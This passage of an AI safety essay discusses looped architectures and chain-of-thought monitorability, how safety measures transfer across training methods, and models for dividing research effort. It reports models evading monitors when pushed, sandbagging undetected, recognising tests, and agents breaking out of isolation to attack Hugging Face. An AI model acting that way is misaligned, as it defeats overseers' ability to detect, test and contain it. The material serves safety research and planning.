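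Looping lets a model do more steps between tokens. If a network has n layers and sends information through a block of m of them r times, its depth is

n + (r − 1)m.

*The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times. Its depth is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, the same as an eight-layer network without loops.

Kahn writes that the final answer is the only text a looped model produces. Raschka disagrees, arguing that loops add hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, but don't limit how much reasoning the model can write out. Raschka's account fits what OpenAI has disclosed about Astra. A model with more loops might need fewer written steps, but so might a larger model without loops.

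Pachocki defended Astra on similar grounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra's depth might be equivalent to a couple of hundred layers, but not thousands, so it can't do very long chains of reasoning without writing something down.

A factor of two may still allow much more hidden reasoning. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an informal test of several models with their written reasoning switched off. Astra's time horizon, roughly the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. According to the post, depth is a poor guide to what a model can do without written reasoning.

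These figures may fit Pachocki's statement better than they seem to. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites earlier experiments in which the horizon without written reasoning doubled whenever the number of layers grew by a factor of 1.3. If h is the horizon and d the depth, that means

h ∝ d^(log 2/log 1.3) ≈ d^2.6,

so doubling the depth would make the horizon about six times as long. This is close to the measured factor of seven. The match could be a coincidence. The earlier experiments had several confounding factors, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Astra has also had much better training than GPT-4. But if the relationship is even roughly right, a limit on depth has to be very tight to keep hidden reasoning from growing.

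OpenAI's tests show that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the cause. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra includes less of this information than Sol and has more control over what it writes. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily behave worse.

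Pachocki says the decline has causes other than changes in architecture. Besides the blending of reasoning with other work, he says models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them solve harder problems without writing anything. If he is right, chain-of-thought monitoring would be weakening even without looped transformers.

According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra links the loss of transparency to architectural choices, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to growing capabilities. Inc. Russia also reports that a small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which raises costs for a company answering millions of requests.

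Outsiders can't separate these causes without comparing Astra with a similar model that has no loops. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, which would help to tell the causes apart.

The greater danger may be that developers add more loops. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily increase Astra's number of loops after training. Huginn can use 64 loops, about twice its average in training. But according to a research summary that Claude Fable wrote for the post's author, the largest looped model on record uses only two loops, so using many may not be worth the extra compute. Pretraining also favors reasoning in text, because it gives models countless examples of people thinking in words and none of thinking in a network's internal states.

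A company that bases its safety case on chain-of-thought monitoring has to keep checking that the monitoring works. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that leading systems must continue to look like language models with monitorable reasoning, unless developers can train another model to translate their internal states into text. It also calls for tests of what a model can do without its chain of thought, which would show how much dangerous work would be invisible to the monitor.

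### Interpretability tools

If reasoning moves into a model's internal states, people might still be able to read those states with interpretability tools. One common tool, the logit lens, takes a model's state partway through its layers and shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. It works because each layer of a transformer adds to a shared running vector, so the output layer can often decode an early version of that vector.

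Some of these tools also work on other architectures. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose applied three techniques to Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running memory forward as LSTMs do. Most of the techniques worked, and the researchers improved some of them by using the running memory. They could steer the models' outputs, read their predictions as they formed and often recover correct answers from models trained to give false ones.

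The evidence for looped transformers is weaker. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project by flowshu, tried the logit lens and an adapted version of it on Huginn, a small looped transformer. The decoded states sometimes showed the model moving from a wrong answer towards the right one. That is encouraging for such a short project, but a tool that works only sometimes on a small model isn't ready to replace a chain-of-thought monitor.

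Changing the optimiser can alter what interpretability researchers find. In theory, the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream should have no special meaning, but in practice a few of them take unusually large values. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to the optimiser Adam, because Adam rescales the updates to each parameter separately. Another optimiser, Muon, works on whole weight matrices, so models trained with it may not show the same pattern. A tool that looks for meaning in those coordinates might then find nothing useful.

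General techniques therefore seem likely to keep working when the architecture changes, but researchers may have to rediscover facts about particular models. Even a technique that works has to be retrained if it relies on examples from the old model. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that use both the chain of thought and the network's internal states. These monitors would be less vulnerable to an unreadable chain of thought, but each new architecture would probably need its own monitor.

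### Testing before release

Developers test a model before release on the assumption that people will then use the same model. If the model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate p is probably low. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, we set the chance of seeing no failures to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer could be 95% confident that the rate on similar tasks was below 0.1%.

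This limit applies only to the parameters the developer tested. With continual learning, each customer's copy could change differently. A company with 10,000 customers would need 30 million tests to check every copy as thoroughly as the original, and it would have to repeat them as the copies continued to learn.

Continual learning could weaken a model's earlier safety training even if nobody intends harm. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Continual learning might do less damage than fine-tuning, because developers could mix in safety examples or limit the size of each update.

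Continual learning could also weaken chain-of-thought monitoring. A reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model would store what it learned as numbers instead of written notes. It might eventually develop concepts that people don't share, making even its written reasoning hard to understand. This is speculation, but it means researchers shouldn't plan to use one of these measures as a backup for the other.

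An agent's behaviour can already change after release, even if its parameters are fixed, because it can keep notes, get new tools or meet other agents. Continual learning would make this problem worse by changing the model itself. A developer could deal with part of the problem by collecting updates in batches, testing the updated model and going back to the previous version if it failed. This would preserve something like today's testing, but the model would learn more slowly.

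### Access controls and isolation

Some safety measures hardly depend on how a system is trained. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, much as a bank might limit what any one employee can do. A developer can restrict a system's access to files and networks without knowing whether it is a transformer or how it reasons. For Astra, OpenAI isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the model.

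How well these measures work depends on how strong the defences are relative to the system's abilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so a system can defeat such measures without a change in training method. The measures should still transfer well to a new training method, unless it causes a sudden jump in hacking ability.

### Thresholds in computation and in capability

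The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for pretraining at

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. For DeepSeek's larger V4 model, that gives at least 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The Act also counts fine-tuning and other work that improves a model before release, so the later stages might take it over the line.

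The threshold relies on training computation being a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Reinforcement learning made it a less reliable guide. R1-Zero's reinforcement stage produced about 5.3 million answers. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the rule of thumb suggests that they took less than 1% as much computation as pretraining the base model. Yet R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from about 16% to more than 70%, though a regulator who looked only at computation would have seen almost no change.

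A bigger gap is that the threshold entirely leaves out computation at the time of use. If a small model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer, as OpenAI found, only the larger model might be above the threshold. Continual learning would add another difficulty, since some training would happen after release.

The threshold is still useful because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and a model can't lower it by doing badly on a test. The Act also lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate models below it, using evidence such as benchmark results and numbers of users. The threshold can therefore work as a first filter, but computation is a worse guide to risk than it was when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger.

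Company safety frameworks usually set thresholds by capability. In the procedure Shah and colleagues describe, a company decides which capabilities would allow severe harm, chooses a test score that would indicate each one, and prepares protections for when a model reaches that score. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

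That definition doesn't depend on how OpenAI trained Astra. A looped transformer or a brain-like system could reach the same threshold, which is a clear advantage over counting operations, but the tests still have to reveal what the model can do.

A model's score depends partly on how much computation testers let it use. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent. Someone who can afford 100 attempts and recognise a success has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of getting one. A company that tested only a single attempt would badly underestimate what that user could do with the model. Developers therefore need to test with at least as much computation as a determined user could buy, and test again when computation gets cheaper.

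Tests can also fail if a model behaves differently because it recognises them. Exame reports an OpenAI study that measured how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. The rate ranged from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and from 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to. Both results make a low score less reassuring, though neither shows that models hid their abilities in ordinary capability tests.

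Capability thresholds also depend on developers having time to act. Shah and colleagues plan to forecast when a model will reach a threshold and prepare protections by then. If a new training method took systems from well below a threshold to well above it in a single training run, the test would detect the danger, but the protections might not be ready.

| Measure | What it assumes about training | What has changed or could change | Known transfers and strength of evidence |
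|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Training can use a score, and people can judge behaviour | AI systems now do much of the judging | From games and robots to language models; strong |
| Understanding of reward hacking | Training rewards an imperfect score | Reinforcement learning made the problem important for language models | From games to reasoning models; strong for the diagnosis, weaker for remedies |
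| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Long reasoning has to pass through readable text, and rewards don't distort it | Latent reasoning, rewards on the reasoning text, and models that can do more without writing | Works on many reasoning models, but less well on Astra; no known transfer to fully latent reasoning |
| Interpretability tools | Internal states have a structure that the tools can read | New architectures and optimisers | Several techniques from transformers to Mamba and RWKV; moderate, and weak for looped models |
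| Testing before release | Parameters stay fixed after the tests | Continual learning | No known transfer; fine-tuning results suggest that later training can weaken safety |
| Access controls and isolation | Almost nothing | Systems that become better at hacking | From ordinary computer security to AI; they don't depend on the method, but agents have broken out |
| Computation thresholds | Training computation indicates capability | Reinforcement learning and longer computation in use | Still applicable to new methods, but a weaker guide to risk |
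| Capability thresholds | Tests reveal what a model can do, and capabilities don't jump | Models that recognise tests, and larger computation budgets in use | Used for chatbots and for agents; promising across methods, but untested on a new paradigm |

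## How to divide safety research among possible methods

Safety researchers can't prepare for every method that developers might use, so they have to choose where to spend their time. They can work on the methods developers use now, on theory that should hold for any method, or on one alternative that they expect to replace LLMs. The best choice depends on how likely developers are to use each method, how much of the work on one method would help with another, and how many people already work on each.

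### Working on current methods

In his 2016 essay on prosaic AGI (AGI built without fundamentally new ideas), Paul Christiano made the case for directing alignment research at current AI methods. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. He argued that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as the architecture and the optimiser, so researchers could make progress without knowing those details.

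In 2016 researchers could already write a program that might become a superhuman reinforcement learner, given enough computing power and tuning, but nobody could write one that carried out any of the alignment proposals. Researchers needed good ideas before they even knew which experiments to run, and learning which optimiser would train AGI wouldn't give them those ideas. Christiano guessed that having the finished AI to study might make them several times more efficient, but he didn't think it would show them how to start. The details most likely to matter were large architectural decisions, and he thought there were relatively few to consider.

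Christiano also expected AGI to use many existing techniques even if it needed some new ideas, so he thought work on those techniques would keep much of its value. The later move of RLHF from simulated robots to language models supports this view. But chain-of-thought monitoring, which nobody was doing in 2016, can depend on a training detail as small as a reward for keeping to one language. Christiano's claim seems right about the proposals he had in mind, but it isn't true of every safety measure developed since.

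Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible solution. He still wanted to find out whether MIRI was right. If it was, developers would learn that they couldn't catch up on alignment after building AGI, and strong evidence of this might persuade them to coordinate or build AI in another way.

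Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan makes a similar bet and gives its reasons in more detail. Shah and colleagues assume "current paradigm continuation", meaning that the current paradigm will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They define the paradigm as relying on scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and looking for more efficient algorithms. This definition covers much more than LLMs. Their examples of AI outside the paradigm are systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human brains.

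Their reasoning is partly practical. They don't think anyone can plan effectively without a basic idea of how developers will build AI, and they want an "anytime" approach, which developers could put in place at short notice.

The remaining evidence concerns the years up to 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Shah and colleagues cite Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who looked for limits in electricity, chips, data and the minimum time for each training step, and concluded that developers could plausibly carry out a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. A rival paradigm would have to compete with an industry that has already bought equipment and trained staff for the current one. Companies also have less reason to fund alternatives while current methods keep improving, and Shah and colleagues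 know of no rival that is close to competitive. They concede that rising costs could push companies towards a paradigm that needs less computation.

They acknowledge that the assumption could be wrong. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but the danger it was meant to prevent also becomes less pressing. If another paradigm takes over, many of their plans will no longer fit and they will have to rethink their whole approach.

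Shah and colleagues separately assume approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities won't jump while computation and research effort grow gradually. This assumption limits how bad a surprise could be, so they plan only for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale could bring. They postpone work on the new risks of superintelligence and on the risk that a system's goals will change as it learns new concepts.

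Continuity in this sense doesn't guarantee people much time to find and fix a problem. If computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes log 10/log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months. If AI systems made everything happen ten times as fast, the same increase would take two months, and progress would be just as continuous by DeepMind's definition. Shah and colleagues accept that this could happen and expect AI systems to do more of the safety research if it does.

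Steven Byrnes's brain-like algorithm shows why they need both assumptions. It would fit their definition of the paradigm because it would learn and search, but if it led to a sudden jump to superintelligence, they would need work they had postponed.

Another difficulty is that current methods keep changing. In a 2023 talk, one AI forecaster recalled how people interested in AI safety had pictured AGI. In 2013 they would probably have described a program that searches through possible actions for the one with the best expected result. By 2018 many expected deep reinforcement learning in a complicated simulated environment, and by 2023 most expected something like a much larger ChatGPT. If his impression is right, someone who always worked on the favourite method would have changed subject twice in ten years. But they would also have been studying language models by the time these became important,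 which is a decent result for a strategy that needs no long-range forecast.

### Theory for any method

MIRI, a nonprofit research organisation, hoped to avoid the forecasting problem by studying questions that don't depend on the method. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, described problems that they thought almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered for alignment in particular. They also wanted problems that people couldn't safely leave to AI. For example, it would be unwise to ask a system with reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to prevent such deception.

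MIRI's researchers looked for such problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. *MIRI's Approach* gives the example of programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible.

If the goal were to maximise a score supplied from outside, we would know in principle what to do. A computer could consider every program (up to some length) that might be producing its observations, discard the ones that contradict what it has seen, and give more weight to the simpler ones that remain. It could then choose the actions that these programs predict will earn the highest score, without needing to know what happens inside them.

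However, nobody gives the computer a score for diamond. It has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI's researchers didn't know how to write that program even with unlimited computing power, so they concluded that some basic concepts were missing and that faster computers wouldn't supply them.

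They took encouragement from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. No real computer could search a tree that large, but programmers needed the idea of the tree before they could invent good shortcuts. Deep Blue beat the world champion about half a century later. *MIRI's Approach* adds the example of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before modern computers existed. It concludes that people are bad at predicting technology decades ahead but fairly good at developing the theory for it.

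These examples, like a list of famous forecasts, are biased towards successes. We remember Turing and Shannon because their theories turned out to be useful, and nobody keeps a list of theories that people developed decades early and never needed. MIRI's programme also depended partly on the method, since it assumed that people would write the first superintelligent AI as new software instead of copying a human brain. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that most alignment work couldn't begin until somebody had a working design.

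MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that its team would split its time about equally between a new agenda for machine learning systems and its earlier theory. In 2017 it made a third set of projects, with much more engineering, its main focus. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this work had largely failed. MIRI (2024) says it then scaled back its alignment research and, from 2023, turned towards policy and public awareness, having concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". After losing a job at MIRI, abramdemski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that it had closed its Agent Foundations team that year.

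The closure doesn't show that the theory was wrong, because MIRI's complaint was about speed. The work that Soares called a failure was the 2017 engineering push, not agent foundations. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion says that the team produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That is evidence of influence, but a company deciding how to train its next model needs a theory it can apply, and a theory that holds for any method can't help if it isn't ready when the method arrives.

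One early reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of AI safety before advanced AI existed, and thought safety and capability had to develop together.

Later critics could use language models as evidence. One argued on LessWrong that many people with views like MIRI's had expected several difficulties that didn't appear. They had thought that specifying complicated human goals would be so laborious and fragile that AI systems would often fail to do what people meant. But GPT-4 usually understood what people wanted, after fairly ordinary training. They had also thought that an AI would need great philosophical advances before it could reason well about its own future behaviour. Yet in Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit principles in plain English, such as "be nice", and then learns from the rewritten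 answers. It also chooses between pairs of answers, as people do in RLHF, and those choices guide its reinforcement learning. The critic thought this had worked well without any such advances.

A defender replied that he had always expected AI to look good until it became powerful enough to be dangerous. If so, both sides predicted helpful chatbots, and their arrival supports neither. Suppose helpful chatbots had a 90% chance under the critic's theory and a 45% chance under the rival theory. Their arrival should then double the odds in favour of the critic's theory (0.9/0.45 = 2). If the chance was 90% under both theories, the odds shouldn't change. The two sides disagree about what the rival theory would have implied in 2015, which is hard to reconstruct unless somebody wrote down probabilities at the time.

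Another critic admitted that in 2019 he had expected it to take much more conceptual work to make a model behave as well as GPT-4. He thought it mattered a great deal when RLHF would stop working. If it keeps working slightly beyond human level, people could use the resulting systems to help align the next ones.

MIRI's researchers wanted theory for any method, but the critics have a good point that the theory was less general than that. A computer that inspects an explicit model of the world and picks the best plan looks a lot like the AGI people imagined in 2013, and not much like a network that predicts text. The methods people expected at the time probably influenced which problems seemed universal. The theory may fit better as developers use reinforcement learning to train agents for longer tasks. It would be easier to trust if someone used it to predict how those agents will fail.

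### Betting on one alternative

Byrnes has focused on a single alternative. *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, describes the same threat model he has had since 2019, in which AGI comes from a brain-like learning algorithm rather than from LLMs.

He has reasons to work on this besides thinking it likely. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them agree, when asked, that algorithms might change, but he finds they answer every other question as if the algorithms will stay the same. He also expects so little warning that people will have to prepare while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant. Preparing that early would be hopeless for a completely unknown method, but neuroscientists can already study brains.

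Some of his research might be useful even if nobody builds brain-like AGI. As he explains in *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished*, the aspects of brain-like AGI that matter for safety would have much in common with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, a known method in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Developers could build a system like that without copying the cortex.

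Byrnes's experience also shows how much work remains once somebody has settled on a method. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and nobody knows what the right one is. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* warns that the wrong one would make the system callously indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes reports in *My AGI safety research* that his work felt fast in 2024, when he mostly studied the neuroscience, but slow and difficult in 2025, when he tried to apply it to alignment. This is only one researcher's experience, but it fits Christiano's view that alignment researchers lack ideas more than they lack details about the method.

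If LLMs reach superintelligence first, much of this research will have been wasted. Byrnes admits that he could be wrong about LLMs and doesn't want to discourage others from planning for superintelligent LLMs. His choice could be sensible even for someone who thinks he is probably wrong, because so few people are working on the alternative. How sensible it is depends on a calculation that Christiano began in 2016.

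### What it would be worth to know the method

Suppose the safety work for each method is completely useless for every other method. This is the worst case for a researcher who doesn't know which method developers will use. She can work on the likeliest one, which has probability p, so a month of her work is worth p useful months on average. If she knew the method, every month would be useful. Knowing would therefore multiply the expected value of her work by

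1/p.

Christiano gave an upper limit on the gain from a perfect forecast, which is 1 divided by the probability of the most likely method. Any overlap between methods makes the gain smaller. Suppose method A has a 50% chance of being used, method B 30% and method C 20%. The limit is 1/0.5 = 2, so a perfect forecast would help a safety researcher no more than doubling her working hours.

A reader of the essay thought that Christiano should have used the probability of the least likely method. The reader imagined a whole field that divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities, then learns the answer and moves everyone to the right method. If the answer is C, the share of useful effort rises from 20% to 100%, a fivefold gain. Here are the two ways of working side by side:

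| Method that developers use | Probability | Useful effort if everyone bets on A | Useful effort with a proportional split | Gain from knowing, with a proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 50% | 2 times |
| B | 30% | 0% | 30% | 3.3 times |
| C | 20% | 0% | 20% | 5 times |

Christiano replied that he meant the expected impact of the first additional unit of effort, which a researcher would spend on the most likely method. He agreed that an unlucky researcher could achieve far less than someone who had known what to work on. In this example, someone who works only on A has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, which is a greater loss than a factor of two.

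The reader accepted this for one person but thought that a group would spread its effort to reduce the risk. The better choice for a group depends on how the value of research grows with effort. If the hundredth researcher adds as much as the first, putting all the effort into A makes 50% of it useful on average, while the proportional split makes 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% useful. The split would then reduce the group's risk but make its average result worse.

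### Diminishing returns

Usually the first few researchers on a problem make the easiest discoveries, and later ones add less. A simple way to represent this is to assume that value grows with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount. If a, b and c are the shares of researchers working on A, B and C, the field should then maximise

0.5 ln a + 0.3 ln b + 0.2 ln c, where a + b + c = 1.

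At the best split, moving a researcher from one method to another gains nothing. This requires 0.5/a = 0.3/b = 0.2/c, where a, b and c are the shares of researchers working on each method. The shares are therefore 50%, 30% and 20%, the same as the probabilities.

We can also calculate what ignorance costs this field. If it knew the method, it would put everyone on it and get ln 1 = 0. Without knowing, it gets

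0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −1.03.

Since e^1.03 ≈ 2.8, the field needs about 2.8 times as many researchers to do as well as a field that knows the method. This figure can exceed Christiano's limit of 2 because his limit applies to a small amount of extra effort, and this one to a whole field with diminishing returns.

Both figures depend on how certain the forecast already is. If three methods have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, Christiano's limit falls to 1.25 and the figure for the field falls to about 1.8. With ten equally likely methods, both rise to 10.

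The logarithm exaggerates the danger of neglecting a method. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula treats leaving a method with no researchers as an infinite loss, even if the method's probability is tiny. If value grows with ln(1 + x/20) instead, where x is the number of researchers, the first few researchers each add nearly the same value, and zero researchers produce zero value. A field of 100 researchers should then assign 60 to A, 28 to B and 12 to C. The most likely method gets a larger share of the researchers than its probability.

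### Work that carries over

The example so far assumes that work on one method never helps with another. If 40% of the work carries over instead, a month of work on A is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 useful months on average, and Christiano's limit falls from 2 to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4.

With logarithmic returns, the best split also changes, to about 79% for A, 21% for B and nothing for C. The loss from not knowing the method falls from 2.8 to about 1.6. Carry-over makes the split less even because C already benefits from 40% of the work on A and B, so a few specialists would add less to it. Concentrating on the most likely method makes more sense the better safety measures transfer.

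Carry-over also affects whether more researchers should join Byrnes in working on brain-like AGI. Suppose that 95 out of 100 researchers work on LLMs and five on brain-like AGI, and let p be the chance that LLMs are the method that matters. With logarithmic returns and no carry-over, one more researcher adds p/95 on LLMs and (1 − p)/5 on brain-like AGI, so LLMs are the better choice only if p is above 95%. If 40% of the work on each method carries over to the other, LLMs have the equivalent of 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 97 researchers, and brain-like AGI has 5 + 0.4 × 95 = 43. LLMs are then the better choice if p is above 97/140, or about 69%. A researcher who gives LLMs an 80% chance should therefore join Byrnes if nothing carries over, but work on LLMs if 40% does.

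Byrnes would probably put the carry-over well below 40%, because he expects alignment to be much harder in the new paradigm. But his 95% figure counts people by what they expect, and some of them do work that would help with any system, such as computer security. Both numbers are also averages, so a neuroscientist who knows little about LLMs might do more good working on brain-like AGI, even if the field as a whole should put more people on LLMs.

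We can judge theory meant to apply to any method in a similar way. Suppose a month of method-independent work is worth g months of work on the correct method, whichever that turns out to be. For one extra researcher with steady returns, a month of work on A is worth an expected 0.5 months on the correct method if nothing carries over, and 0.7 if 40% does. Method-independent work is the better choice only if g is above 0.5 in the first case or 0.7 in the second. MIRI's assessment of its own pace makes that hard to believe for agent foundations. It is much easier to believe for access controls and isolation, which also require no assumptions about training.

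Theory does better in this calculation if some of the probability belongs to methods nobody has described. If C stands for all such methods, nobody can specialise in it, and the field can prepare for it only through carry-over or method-independent work. Shah and colleagues support some long-term research of this kind, including agent foundations and the mathematical verification of programs, even though their plan concentrates on current methods.

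### Methods that could arrive soon

Methods likely to arrive soon deserve a larger share of safety research than their probability alone would justify, because people will have less time to work on them later. If AGI is decades away, many more researchers will probably study its safety before it arrives, so an hour of work today will make less difference. Christiano guessed in 2016 that alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. He also thought prosaic AGI was more likely if AI arrived early, since developers would have had less time to discover new ideas.

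With logarithmic returns, each method's share should be proportional to its probability multiplied by its urgency. Suppose that B could arrive within a few years, while A and C are much further off. If work on B is three times as urgent, the weights are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and B should get 0.9/1.6 ≈ 56% of the researchers although A is more likely. The table shows the best division of 100 researchers under each assumption, always with logarithmic returns:

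| Assumption | A (50% likely) | B (30% likely) | C (20% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over, equal urgency | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% carry-over, equal urgency | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No carry-over, B three times as urgent | 31 | 56 | 13 |
| No carry-over, B ten times as urgent | 14 | 81 | 5 |

Safety research on current methods is usually more urgent, because developers can use those methods without waiting for a discovery. DeepMind's "anytime" approach reflects similar reasoning, since Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. But urgency also depends on how long people will have to prepare once they know which method matters. Byrnes expects at most two years, so on his view brain-like AGI needs early work even if it is 20 years away.

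Nearly all the inputs to these calculations are guesses. The probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the carry-over of 40% are only examples, and the logarithm is a convenient assumption about diminishing returns that nobody has tested on safety research. Christiano described his factor of ten as a guess from simple rules of thumb, and Byrnes's 95% is a rough impression of the field. The calculations also leave out the chance that alignment is impossible for one of the methods, as some at MIRI believed about prosaic AGI. A funder can use them to see which disagreements would change the answer, but not to decide exactly how many people to hire.

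Carry-over is probably the easiest of these guesses to replace with a measurement. Researchers could try safety measures developed on standard transformers, unchanged, on a looped model or on HRM-Text, and record how much of each measure's benefit remains and how many months of work it takes to restore the rest. This would give the calculation at least one measured number, though the results might not apply to a brain-like algorithm that nobody has built.

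## How early to do safety research

A month of safety research can be worth much more in one year than in another. The philosopher Toby Ord examined why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He discussed existential risks (those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future) in general, but often used AI as his example.

### Reasons to work later and reasons to work earlier

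Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like. A researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may then learn that AI wasn't the greatest risk, that she studied the wrong part of it, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He didn't calculate this figure, but a few ordinary uncertainties are enough to give a value that low. Suppose a researcher had a 50% chance of choosing the right risk, a 50% chance of then choosing the right approach, and a 50% chance of doing work that nobody else would have done. If later tools would also have made her twice as productive, her early work has an expected value of 0.5⁴ =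 1/16, or about 6%, of the work she could do later, once she knew all this.

Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. One is what Ord calls course setting, which means checking whether people are heading in the wrong direction and redirecting them before they waste more effort. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation more efficient, brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner. Growth increases how much work people can do later, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of research. Some research also has serial depth, meaning people must finish one stage before starting the next. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

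Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. This advice assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, so his reasoning now supports specific research more strongly than it did then. The case is stronger still if powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, as Google DeepMind assumes in its safety plan, because growth loses most of its advantage over so short a period. Money that earns 3% a year doubles in about 23 years but gains only 13% in four.

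Researchers still can't predict training methods far ahead, but this matters less for some safety measures than for others. It is a serious problem for an interpretability tool that relies on patterns left by one optimiser, but hardly affects access controls. The 2016 description of reward hacking was still useful nine years later, so the estimate of "less than a tenth" was too pessimistic for at least some early research.

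Ord accepted that early research on a specific risk can be worthwhile if it shows people where to focus or gives the field academic credibility. One reader thought he still undervalued interesting early research as a way to attract people who want to do research, since talking about research attracts people who like to talk.

### The case for waiting

One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum knew of no case in which people had accurately predicted how an important technology would behave, and made it safe, before developing it. People usually discover a technology's problems by using it. The sceptic also argued that anyone who understood an AI system well enough to control its goals would understand it well enough to build it, so nobody could solve the safety problem before knowing how to build the system.

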